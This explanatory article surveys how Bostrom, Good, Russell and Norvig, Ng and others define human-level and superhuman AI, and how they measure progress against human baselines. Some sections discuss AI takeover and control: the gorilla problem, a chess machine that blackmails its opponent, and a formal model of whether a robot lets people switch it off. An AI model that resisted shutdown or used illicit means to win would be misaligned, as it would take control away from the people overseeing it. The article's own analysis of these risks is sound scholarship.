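# How AI textbooks and commentators describe the path from human-level to superhuman performance

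## What do "human-level" and "superhuman" mean?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe how good a machine is by comparing it with people. A human-level system performs about as well as people do, and a superhuman system performs better than every human on a stated task or set of tasks. Most general accounts of the field describe some version of a path in which machines start out much worse than people at an activity, match them, and then surpass them. Chess programs did this in the second half of the twentieth century, and many writers expect machines to do the same for thinking in general. They call the human-level stage artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at about human level or better. The later stage is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually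 all domains.

"Human-level" and "superhuman" have a precise meaning only when a writer specifies which people the machine is compared with, on which tasks, and under what conditions. Writers often leave some of this out, so one writer can call a machine superhuman and another can call the same machine far below human level without either getting the facts wrong.

### Benchmarks, baselines and percentiles

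A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand photographs to label or a set of exam questions with an answer key. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, researchers can compare this year's system with one from five years ago. To compare a system with people, they also need a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark.

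The comparison then depends heavily on who was in the human group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI on chemical and biological topics, asks developers to state how many people took the test, how much time they had and what resources they could use. Developers who call their baseline "expert" must also name the participants' fields of expertise. They must report any important difference between the test given to people and the test given to the machine. These details matter because the same machine could score below biologists who had a week and a search engine, but above biologists who had an hour and a pencil.

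A percentile shows where one score ranks within a group, so a contestant at the 75th percentile has done better than three quarters of the field. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), gives the example of Dr. Fill, a program that finished in the top quarter at the 2012 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament. People who enter crossword tournaments are unusually good at crosswords, so the same performance would have ranked much higher among ordinary newspaper readers. The ranking also doesn't show how uneven the program was. Dr. Fill perfectly completed the puzzle human contestants found hardest, but got stuck on a couple of odd ones that required spelling backwards or writing answers diagonally.

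### Which people?

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "superhuman" a vague term because it could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or all of humanity working together. These standards differ widely. In chess, for example, even a weak program can beat most adults, who play badly or not at all.

A single paper can use more than one of these standards. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) opens with AlphaGo, which defeated champions at the board game Go, and OpenAI's system, which did the same at the video game Dota 2. It then turns to classification, where a system sorts items into categories, and compares systems with the average annotator, an ordinary person who labels the data. This is a lower standard than the one used for games, since a chess program would not be called superhuman for beating the average player. Using the average annotator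 as the standard, the paper finds that some existing models were already superhuman at judging the sentiment of a text and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

The lower bar has a practical reason. The rules of chess determine who wins, but the answer key for a sentiment test usually comes from people's judgments, so nobody can directly observe a machine being right where the annotators are wrong. The 2021 paper calculates limits on how accurate the model and the annotators could be, then uses them to calculate a level of confidence that the model beats the average annotator. That result is respectable but much weaker than showing that the model beats every annotator, let alone every expert.

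*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that claims of superhuman performance in natural language understanding at the time were not adequately supported. One of its recommendations is that test makers publish each annotator's answers, so that others can calculate the best and worst annotators' scores and the gap between them. If only the average is published, readers can't tell whether a machine has outscored the middle of the group or the best annotator in it.

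The fourth bar, all of humanity together, rarely appears in definitions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) considered whether a company or the scientific community might already count as a superintelligence, since both can do things that no individual can. He ruled them out, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For instance, no one can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

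### One task or all of them?

A narrow system does one kind of task, while a general system does many. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, which is separate from how well it does each one. Three familiar machines show that a system can rate high on one and low on the other.

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive. It is superhuman if the word means outperforming the best person at a single task, even though it can do nothing besides arithmetic.

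IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess engines have improved since. But Bostrom writes that such an AI "plays chess; it can do no other." Some experts in the late 1950s had thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. Bostrom explains that one might have supposed that great chess required abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's mind. A special-purpose algorithm on fast processors turned out to be enough.

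*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of research on AI risk, describes AI systems as having remained mostly narrow, with language models as the notable exception. Developers train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and users set it different tasks by describing them in the prompt. The paper's example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that could add numbers, summarize text, answer questions and write essays without separate training for each.

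Whether a present-day chatbot counts as human-level or superhuman depends almost entirely on how the terms are defined. It can answer questions on more subjects, in more languages, than any one person could, so it is superhuman in breadth of knowledge. Whether it matches a trained professional depends on the profession and the task. If "human-level" means able to do every task that people do, the chatbot falls short because it cannot do physical work such as cutting hair or carrying plates.

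Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks a system must be able to do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of terminology, collects about twenty of them. Some require a "wide range" of tasks, one requires "almost all tasks that humans can solve", and others require everything a human can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically ...". An essay in the magazine Noema, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects that this wording leaves anything without a market price out of the definition of intelligence. It also objects to the word "superhuman", arguing that applying it to an unthinking thing devalues the idea of a human. Neither objection bears on whether a machine outscores people at a given job, but the first identifies a real choice, since whether a system counts as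 human-level depends in large part on which tasks are chosen.

### At what price?

Tests of ability seldom include cost, so it is easy to forget. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asks in its reference page *Human-Level AI* (2014) whether a machine that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, or whether it must also cost no more than a human. The group thinks both definitions are useful, for different questions. A machine at any cost is enough to raise the questions of how people would respond to it and whether it would use illicit means to get resources. Anyone asking when machines will replace workers, or make the economy grow very fast, needs the definition that includes cost. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, adds that the expensive version could plausibly come years before the affordable one, and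 that people often imagine the two arriving together because they have not distinguished them.

A lower price can also make up for lower quality, so machines could replace workers without matching their skill. In AI Impacts' example, machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply.

Two well-known series of researcher surveys use the abbreviation HLMI for different things. In the surveys that Bostrom reports, it stands for "human-level machine intelligence", a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. In the surveys that AI Impacts describes, from 2016 and 2022, it stands for "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The later definition covers all tasks instead of most professions, requires machines to outperform humans instead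 of matching them, and adds a cost requirement. A forecaster could therefore give dates decades apart for the two without contradicting themselves.

Grace points out that, on the all-tasks reading, the first machine to be at least human-level at everything would seem extremely superhuman to most people. Machines acquire different skills at different times, so by the time a machine matches people at the last skill, it will be far ahead on the others, such as arithmetic. AI Impacts also considers a looser reading, in which a "human-level" machine is competitive with a human overall but better at some tasks and worse at others, and finds it hard to define usefully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so by that measure a microscope might count as superhuman.

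### Early statements of the far end

The idea that machines would surpass people is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He did not define the state that would follow.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard is demanding because the machine must outperform the cleverest person in each activity, and must do so in all of them. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, because designing machines is one of those activities.

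Good also had little interest in stopping at human level. In 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could build one, doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent machine.

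Later writers repeat Bostrom's definitions more often than any others. His 1998 paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. In 2014 he defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...", wording that the Institute for Law & AI reprints. In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) explained that Bostrom needs the clause about many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, "from arithmetic to chess", and without it a calculator would count as superintelligent.

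| Term | Source | Compared with | On what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good, 1965 | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| Human-level machine intelligence | Surveys in Bostrom, 2014 | A typical human | Most professions | At least equal |
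| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts | Human workers | Every task | Better, and cheaper |
| Superhuman classifier | *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* | The average annotator | One labeling task | Any margin |

Turing, Good and Bostrom all describe the superhuman end of the path by comparison with people, but none of them gives a unit for measuring how far past people a system is. "Far", "much" and "greatly" mean that the gap is large, but they give readers no way to judge whether one superintelligence is twice as far past us as another, or what "twice" would mean. One of the other definitions in the Institute for Law & AI's list uses a vivid analogy, AI "as much smarter than us as we are smarter than insects", but it doesn't measure the gap between people and insects either.

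Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or about 10<sup>17</sup> pounds. This was a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, which was put at 100,000 million pounds or more. The unit measures the machine's usefulness in money rather than its ability, and Good was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

Superhuman performance is easier to measure in a single game, because machines that no person can beat can still be ranked by playing one another. Some games also have a limit on how well anyone can play. Bostrom recounts that Jonathan Schaeffer's team produced a checkers program that always makes the best possible move, so no player can ever surpass it.

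### Definitions, charts and explanations

Later texts define the stages of the path from human-level to superhuman performance, chart progress along it, and explain what drives that progress. One book may do all three within a few pages, and readers can easily take support for one as support for another.

A definition lets people check whether a stage such as superintelligence has arrived, but it doesn't show that anyone will ever reach it. A chart records what machines have scored and when. Bostrom's table of game-playing programs is a similar record in words, rating each game with labels such as "expert level" or "superhuman". Such a record can show that machines surpassed the best players at Othello and Scrabble, but extending that conclusion to science or politics requires a further argument. An explanation supplies such an argument by naming a cause, as Good did with machines that design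 better machines, though it can be right about the cause and badly wrong about the speed.

Bostrom separates at least some of these ideas. The opening chapter of *Superintelligence* includes a graph of world economic output rising steeply, but then says that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on fitting curves. A few paragraphs later, it introduces the book's best-known image of the path, a train that may not even slow down at "Humanville Station" on its way to the superhuman stop just beyond. Readers can agree on what counts as human-level and superhuman and still disagree about how fast AI is approaching those levels, or whether it can reach them.

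## What do the standard AI textbooks say about machines beyond human level?

The most widely used AI textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Norvig was a director of research at Google when the latest edition came out. In the preface to that edition, they mention a list of more than 1,400 schools that have used the book.

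Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, 2003, 2009 and 2020. In the first edition they asked what would happen if AI succeeded, and by the fourth they warned in the opening chapter that people might lose control of it. They wrote much less about the path from human level to superintelligence. They did not divide it into stages, propose a unit for measuring it, or offer a date of their own.

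### From an open question to a warning

The last section of the 1995 edition is titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell traces the question to a David Lodge novel, in which a young man asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question confuses them, because they have cared more about combat than truth. Russell thought AI researchers were in a similar position. They had always aimed for human-level or superhuman AI but had given little or no thought to what would happen if they achieved it. He says the 1995 section mentions good and bad outcomes and reaches "no firm conclusions".

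In the *Philosophical Foundations* chapter of their textbook's 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig name six ways AI might do harm. Five are social problems, such as lost jobs, lost privacy and too much or too little leisure. The sixth is that "the success of AI might mean the end of the human race".

The blog post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011) reports that the 2009 edition keeps that entry and gives it three and a half pages, while the other risks get a paragraph or two each. Russell and Norvig describe three things that could go wrong. A system might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defense system detects an attack that isn't happening. Its designers might give it a bad objective. For example, a machine with the goal of minimizing human suffering could decide to end the human race, since people always find a way to suffer. A system that learns might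 also become something its designers never intended. Russell and Norvig discuss machines beyond human level under this third risk. They quote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, then turn to writers who took it up, including Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

They also imagine a very powerful machine reading about human morals. It learns that people think it acceptable to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and it applies the same reasoning to human brains. The example depends on a large gap between the machine and people, but they don't specify how large, and the example doesn't require it.

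Most of this material reports other people's opinions. In the 2009 *Introduction*, "human-level AI" is the name that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nils Nilsson and Patrick Winston, all founders of the field, gave their own project. They were unhappy that researchers kept improving programs for single tasks, such as driving or chess, and wanted a return to machines that think, learn and create. AGI is a related subfield that held its first conference in 2008 and looks for a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Both descriptions concern generality, and neither covers what happens after a machine matches people. Russell and Norvig also give their own view, calling the scenario in which a learning system develops in unintended ways "the most serious" and the only one of the three that is unique to AI.

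In 2020 Russell and Norvig moved the subject to the front of *Artificial Intelligence*. The opening chapter now defines artificial superintelligence as "intelligence that far surpasses human ability". This is looser than Bostrom's definition because it doesn't specify which humans it refers to and lacks the clause about many domains that rules out calculators, though the surrounding pages make clear that Russell and Norvig mean something general. The definition comes in a sentence about concerns that others had raised, but the discussion after it is their own.

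### The gorilla problem

Russell and Norvig's central image is the gorilla problem. About seven million years ago, a now-extinct primate evolved, with one branch leading to gorillas and another to humans. Today gorillas have "essentially no control over their future", because people make the decisions that affect them. Russell and Norvig ask whether superhuman AI would put people in the gorillas' position. If so, they write, perhaps researchers should stop work on AI and give up the benefits it might bring.

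Russell (2022) explains the reasoning behind the image in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the journal Daedalus. He argues that intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species, so when people build machines with superhuman intelligence, they will face the problem of keeping power forever over things more powerful than themselves.

Under this argument, a machine could be a threat while it was still worse than people at many things, and so well before it met Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence. When Martin Ford interviewed Russell for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of conversations with AI researchers, Russell pointed out that apes have better short-term memories than people. This hasn't helped them, because human dominance comes from making better decisions in the real world.

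Russell and Norvig acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with gorillas, which is that gorillas did not design humans. If superhuman AI were a black box from outer space, they write, it would be wise to be cautious about opening it. But people design AI systems, so if a machine took control, the cause would be a design failure. They think the failure would likely be in the objective. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. A chess machine able to act beyond the board might hypnotize or blackmail its opponent, because its designers asked only that it win.

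The textbook comes closest to stating a law about ability when it says that "the more intelligent the system, the more negative the consequences" of a wrong objective. This ranks systems but doesn't measure them. It gives no level of intelligence at which the consequences become unacceptable, and the gorilla comparison doesn't address how quickly a machine might go from matching people to dominating them.

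The image has since spread beyond computer science. *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024), a commentary for Project Syndicate, opens with it and puts the split between the two lineages at around ten million years ago. The three-million-year difference doesn't matter to the argument, which depends only on where the two species ended up.

### How readers judged the two treatments

The 2011 blog post about the third edition appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many members already worried about AI risk, and its author thought the textbook handled the subject well. One reader called the coverage the biggest boost in legitimacy that work on safe AI had ever received. Others objected to details, and one asked what the many different approaches to AGI had to do with the paper to which Russell and Norvig trace it, a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff on inductive inference (reasoning from observations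 to general rules). Another replied that Solomonoff was the first to specify mathematically a system that could, in principle, learn anything learnable by a computable system. The paper is therefore a reasonable origin for AGI only if "general" means truly universal, rather than about as general as a person.

A second dispute concerned Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to the textbook, the challenge that follows from Yudkowsky's work is to design evolving AI systems under "checks and balances". A reader doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said this was the challenge. Someone else defended the passage as a simplification for beginners. The first reader replied that the authors had already spent five pages explaining mechanism design, the economic theory behind the phrase, so they had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or were disagreeing with him without admitting it.

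The 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence* drew praise for making the case in its introductory material and in the authors' own voice. A post excerpting the book noted that they had previously surveyed what various scholars thought. The sharpest objection was to the introduction's claim that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective".

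The result comes from a small model in which a robot can either act or first defer to a human, who allows the action if it is good for her and switches the robot off if it isn't. Let *u* be the value of the action to the human, which the robot does not know. Acting is worth the expected value of *u*. Deferring is worth the expected value of max(*u*, 0), because the human blocks the action whenever *u* is negative. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Acting is worth 6 − 2 = 4, and deferring is worth 6. The two options are worth the same only if the robot is certain that the action will do no harm.

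Critics replied that "if and only if" is plainly false of machines in general, since a programmer could reward a machine for shutting down. Defenders answered that the statement holds inside the model and that the introduction should have restricted it to that case. Russell put the claim more carefully in his 2022 essay, writing that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a "nonnegative incentive" to allow itself to be switched off.

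Some critics went further and argued that uncertainty about objectives leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved, since training might still produce a machine with goals nobody chose. The model also assumes that the human knows whether the robot's action is good for her. This is reasonable if the robot proposes to book a hotel room, but much less so if a machine beyond human level proposes a plan that no human can understand.

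### Rational rather than human

The book has so little about stages partly because Russell and Norvig don't measure intelligence against people. Their 2009 introduction sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behavior, and by whether they judge a machine by its likeness to humans or against an ideal. Russell and Norvig choose behavior and the ideal, and define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. They compare this choice to aeronautics, where engineers succeeded once they stopped imitating birds, and where no textbook defines the goal as making machines that fly so exactly like pigeons that they fool other pigeons.

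Human level has no special status on this scale. A person is one more agent whose decisions fall short of the best possible, and the theory doesn't change when a machine's decisions become slightly better than a person's. The scale does have a top, at least for a stated objective, but according to the textbook, always doing the right thing isn't feasible in complicated environments because it would take too much computation. Even an extremely superhuman machine would therefore fall short of perfect rationality.

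The book's layout fits this approach. In the 2020 Global Edition, Russell and Norvig give about three pages of the opening chapter to the risks and benefits of AI, and about eleven pages to a final chapter on its future. They organize the final chapter by the parts of a system, under AI components and AI architectures, and include no heading for levels of ability.

The section on the state of the art again compares machines with people. In 2009 it mostly listed applications, including a driverless car that crossed 132 miles of desert and a program that planned military logistics in hours instead of weeks. It also included Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. According to the section, human players studied the loss and managed to draw a few later matches before computers began winning convincingly.

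The 2020 edition has a much longer list of comparisons. *State of the Art and Risks*, a set of course slides that follows this part of the book, gives the tasks on which AI systems had "reportedly met or exceeded human-level performance" by 2019:

- **Games:** chess, Go, poker, Pac-Man, Jeopardy!, Quake III, Dota 2, StarCraft II and various Atari games.
- **Perception and language:** recognizing objects in the ImageNet photograph collection, speech recognition in a limited domain, and Chinese-to-English translation in a restricted domain.
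- **Medicine and biology:** detecting skin cancer and prostate cancer, diagnosing diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease), and protein folding.

The list does not specify which humans the systems were compared with. In chess and Go the systems beat world champions, but for an entry such as skin cancer detection, it is unclear whether the comparison was with specialists or general practitioners. "Met or exceeded" also groups matching human performance with surpassing it, and a study of the path from one to the other would need to separate them.

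The slides also give scores for a few benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection in photographs (error rate) | 28% in 2010 | 2% in 2017 | Better |
| Open-ended questions about images (accuracy) | 55% in 2015 | 68% | Worse; people score 83% |
| SQuAD, questions about a text (F1 score) | 60 in 2015 | 95 in 2019 | Better |
| SQuAD 2, a variant of SQuAD (F1 score) | 62 | 90 one year later | Better |

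SQuAD is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and its F1 score measures how closely a system's answers match the reference answers. A 2021 report by AI100, Stanford's long-running study of artificial intelligence, gives a reason for caution about the last two rows. It found that models with superhuman scores on question-answering benchmarks were exploiting spurious correlations, which are patterns in the test that happen to point to the right answer. The models still did much worse than people on questions that arise naturally, so the textbook's scores alone would have given too high an estimate of how well machines could answer questions.

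Norvig has used a more modest standard. According to the blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, he agreed in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from not usable to usable in twenty years. Five years later both were on the textbook's list, though only for restricted domains.

Russell doubts that victories over people should be treated as milestones. He told Ford that Deep Blue was basically a demonstration of algorithms that researchers had designed thirty years earlier, which engineers gradually improved and ran on faster and faster hardware. The real advances, such as ways of reducing the number of moves a program must examine, had come decades before the match. A chart of wins and losses against champions would put the breakthrough in 1997, long after those advances.

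The forecasts in the same part of the book are for when AI will be as competent as people, and do not cover how long machines would then take to become superintelligent. In Ford's interviews, experts gave years from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099. The slides summarize a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues as 50% by 2066 and 10% by 2025, with some respondents answering "never".

### Organizations, and a subject that moves

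*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, suggests that some agents may already be more intelligent than people. A single ant may not be very intelligent, but a colony finds food, exploits it effectively and adapts when conditions change. Companies likewise make products that require more skills than any individual could master. No one person can understand a modern computer from its circuits to its software, but organizations manufacture computers every day. In the second edition's chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Poole and Mackworth conclude that human society, considered as an agent, is "arguably the most intelligent agent known".

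This contradicts Bostrom, who refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They disagree because they use different definitions. Poole and Mackworth define intelligence by external behavior, so that "acting intelligently is being intelligent". By that definition, a company that does what no person can do has a strong claim to being more intelligent than a person. Bostrom required a superintelligence to be a single mind that is better than people in practically every field, which a company is not. Readers who accept Poole and Mackworth's view have to treat "more intelligent than a person" as a fairly low standard, since companies met it long ago.

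In a 2022 essay, Russell partly adopts the higher bar by defining general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans, "or collections of humans", can. A machine that matched one talented engineer would not qualify, because a firm of engineers can do more. Poole and Mackworth (2023) devote part of the third edition of their textbook to the social impacts of AI and likely future scenarios.

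Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight took a third approach in their 1991 textbook. Under their definition, which Russell and Norvig quote in the 2009 introduction, AI researchers try to get computers to do whatever people do better "at the moment". By this definition, a task leaves the field once computers do it better than people. Chess was part of AI in 1991 but no longer is, because computers now play it better than any person. If machines ever surpassed people at everything, AI would have nothing left to study.

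Russell and Norvig include Kurzweil's 1990 definition in the same group as Rich and Knight's. Kurzweil defines AI as the art of creating machines that perform functions that require intelligence "when performed by people". Chess still takes intelligence when a person plays it, so a chess program counts as AI no matter how strong it gets. Under Rich and Knight's definition, chess would stop counting once programs played it better than people.

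The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence* describes a similar shift outside textbooks, the "AI effect", in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Its example is software that reads printed characters. The AI effect is a change of opinion about what intelligence is, whereas Rich and Knight's definition only sets a research agenda, and a person could accept it while still thinking that chess takes intelligence. Both make progress hard to see, because tasks no longer count once machines have mastered them. Russell and Norvig no longer include Rich and Knight's definition in their opening discussion. Their 2020 section *What Is AI?* explains the approaches in prose, without the old table of quotations.

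### Russell's reading argument

Outside the textbook, Russell describes the path more fully, and his account has no human-level stage in the usual sense. He told Ford that AGI would not be "a single finishing line that we cross". Machines would overtake people in one kind of problem after another, as they had in arithmetic, chess and Go, and early AGI systems would be "very spiky", meaning far ahead in some directions and behind in others. His examples in the Daedalus essay are a search engine, which has a very good memory but cannot plan, and a chess program, which is the reverse. Like Grace, he expects machines to be far ahead of people in many areas by the time they are competent in all of them. His reason is that computers have so much more speed, memory and capacity to take in information.

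Russell's main example is reading. A person can read only a tiny fraction of the books that exist, but a machine that could read at all could read practically all of them. Therefore, Russell told Ford, an AGI that gets past "kindergarten reading level" will go on to surpass everything people have ever done and will know far more than any person. He added that machines will far exceed people along various important dimensions but may be "fairly stunted" along others. At the head of the chapter in Ford's book, however, the claim looks like a forecast of sudden superiority in everything.

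Language models provide a partial test of the argument. Russell wrote in 2022 that such systems process, in a few days, thousands of times more text than any human has ever read. His forecast about how much machines would read had come true, as had much of his forecast about how broad their knowledge would be. But he also found their understanding of language "brittle and often parrot-like", which matches what AI100 reported about question answering a year earlier. Reading nearly everything had not made those models better than people at using what they had read. Models have become far more capable since then, so these judgments now matter mainly because they show that wide knowledge came before dependable use of it.

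Russell could answer that the early models had not learned to read in his sense. He gave Ford a demanding test of reading, in which a machine studies a chemistry textbook and then solves real exam problems for the right reasons, showing its derivations. By that standard, the evidence from 2022 doesn't refute his argument. But then "kindergarten reading level" is a poor name for the threshold, because a child who has just reached it can't learn chemistry from a textbook either. The argument works only if basic reading leads quickly to expert understanding, and Russell's reasons support only the claim that a machine would read fast.

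He did not expect the remaining steps to come from scale. In *Human Compatible* he asks whether rapid progress means that machines are about to overtake people, answers "No", and explains that several breakthroughs have to come first. His slides for a 2021 Berkeley lecture, *The Future of AI*, list four things still missing from general-purpose AI:

- real understanding of language
- the integration of learning with knowledge
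- long-range thinking at multiple levels of abstraction
- the cumulative discovery of concepts and theories

The Daedalus essay has a similar list, and Russell writes there that it seems overly optimistic to think more data or computing power would be enough.

In the interview with Ford, Russell explains why long-range thinking is difficult. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, could look 20 or 30 moves ahead. A person typing one paragraph sends tens of millions of control signals to the muscles, so a robot planning signal by signal could look only a few milliseconds ahead. People manage by planning in large units, such as "write another chapter this afternoon", and filling in the smaller steps as they go. Russell thought that a machine able to invent such units for itself would be a long way toward human-level performance in the real world.

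Russell declined to predict when the obstacles he had named would be overcome. He likes to tell the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms in a speech on September 11, 1933. Leo Szilard read a report of it the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's claim that something is impossible can be overturned within a day, but it is a single case, and Russell chose it because the reversal was so fast. He also quotes McCarthy's 1977 estimate that success would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that almost nothing could prove it wrong. When Ford pressed him, Russell said he expected AGI within his children's lifetime.

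Russell's essay estimates the economic value of general-purpose AI. Raising everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and Russell values the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion in today's money. Like Good's megakeynes, this measures a machine's usefulness rather than its intelligence. The estimate assumes no revolutionary inventions, only that machines would apply existing knowledge more effectively and on a larger scale. It therefore covers machines that can do what people and organizations already do, and Russell gives no comparable figure for machines that can do more.

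## Why do machine-learning textbooks expect progress to slow near human level?

Engineers usually improve AI systems one task at a time, and their textbooks describe the path past human level in the same way. The best-known account is *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a book of practical advice by Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches popular online courses in machine learning. Ng writes that progress is usually faster while machines are catching up with people and slower once they have overtaken them. He draws on his experience of building such systems, but the figures in his examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate why a slowdown could happen without measuring how large or common it is.

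Ng mostly has in mind supervised learning, in which people label examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat", and a system learns to reproduce the labels. People who are good at a task can supply accurate labels and work out why the system makes mistakes. If it transcribes "a pair of apples" as "a pear of apples", an engineer can ask how a listener would know which word was meant, then change the system to use the same information. People's scores also show what is achievable. If they get 2% of cases wrong and the system gets 10% wrong, the engineer knows that at least eight percentage points of its error are avoidable.

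People can offer much less help on tasks they do badly. Ng's example is the stock market, which almost nobody can predict. If a program predicts it no better than random guessing, its designers have no expert to learn from and little idea how much better it could get.

People gradually lose the ability to help a system improve as it gets better than them. Suppose people make errors on 10% of a set of audio clips and a system makes errors on 8%. The system might be much better than people at noisy recordings but still worse at very fast speech. People can still supply better transcripts of the fast clips, so the system can keep improving quickly even though its average score is better than theirs.

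The other reason to expect a slowdown is that there may be little left to gain. People are so good at recognizing objects and understanding speech that a system matching them may already be close to the best possible score.

### How much error is avoidable?

The best possible score is often below 100%. If 14% of the clips in a speech test are too noisy for anyone to make out the words, even a perfect system would get about 14% wrong. The lowest error rate that any method could reach from the inputs is called the Bayes error. Engineers can't measure it directly, so on tasks that people do well, Ng uses human error as an estimate. Bayes error can't be higher than human error, because people have already achieved that rate, but it may be lower.

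Engineers also track two error rates for the system itself. Training error is its error rate on the examples it learned from, and development error is its error rate on separate examples that they hold back for testing. Ng uses these to define two gaps, noting that statisticians define bias and variance differently:

- **Avoidable bias** = training error − estimated Bayes error
- **Variance** = development error − training error

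A large avoidable bias means the system hasn't learned its training examples well enough, and the usual remedy is a bigger model. A large variance means it does much worse on new examples than on the ones it was trained on. The remedies are more training data or regularization, techniques that discourage a system from memorizing its examples. Collecting more data usually does little for bias, so a team that misjudges which of the two is larger can waste a lot of work.

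Take two cat recognizers with identical scores, one tested on clear photographs and the other on blurry ones:

| | Clear photographs | Blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | 1% | 7.5% |
| Training error | 8% | 8% |
| Development error | 10% | 10% |
| Avoidable bias | 7 points | 0.5 points |
| Variance | 2 points | 2 points |
| What to try first | A bigger model | More data or regularization |

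The system for clear photographs still makes many more errors on its training examples than people do. The other system is nearly as good as people on its training examples, and if human error is a good estimate of Bayes error, a bigger model could reduce its training error by only half a percentage point.

### Which people set the target?

*Understanding Human Level Performance*, a lecture from Ng's deep learning course, uses the example of diagnosing patients from medical images. An untrained person gets 3% wrong, a typical doctor 1%, an experienced doctor 0.7%, and a team of experienced doctors who discuss each image 0.5%. Ng uses the team's error rate to estimate Bayes error because it shows that 0.5% is possible. He would accept a lower standard for deciding whether to use the system, since beating a typical doctor might be enough in some settings.

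The choice of which doctors set the human-level standard hardly matters while a system is far behind them. With a training error of 5% and a development error of 6%, the avoidable bias is 4 to 4.5 points, depending on the doctors chosen. The variance is only 1 point, so the advice is to reduce bias in every case.

Now suppose the training error falls to 0.7% and the development error to 0.8%. The avoidable bias is zero when measured against one experienced doctor, so only the variance of 0.1 points seems worth reducing. But it is 0.2 points, twice the variance, when the team is the benchmark. Engineers who had tested only individual doctors would not know that the system could still do better on its training examples.

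Once the system also beats the team, designers can no longer use human scores to tell whether avoidable bias remains. Suppose the system reaches a training error of 0.3% and a development error of 0.4%. If Bayes error is 0.1%, there is still avoidable bias, but if it is 0.3%, there is none and a bigger model won't help. The team's 0.5% error is consistent with either figure. The system can still improve, but its designers have lost one way of deciding what to try next.

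### When people disagree about the answer

Ng later became more critical of human-level performance as a target. In his newsletter piece *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, he describes building systems to detect scratches and dents on manufactured products and finding that experts often disagreed about what counted as a scratch. When the "correct" answer is itself one person's label for the same picture, a low human score mainly reflects disagreement among the people labeling it.

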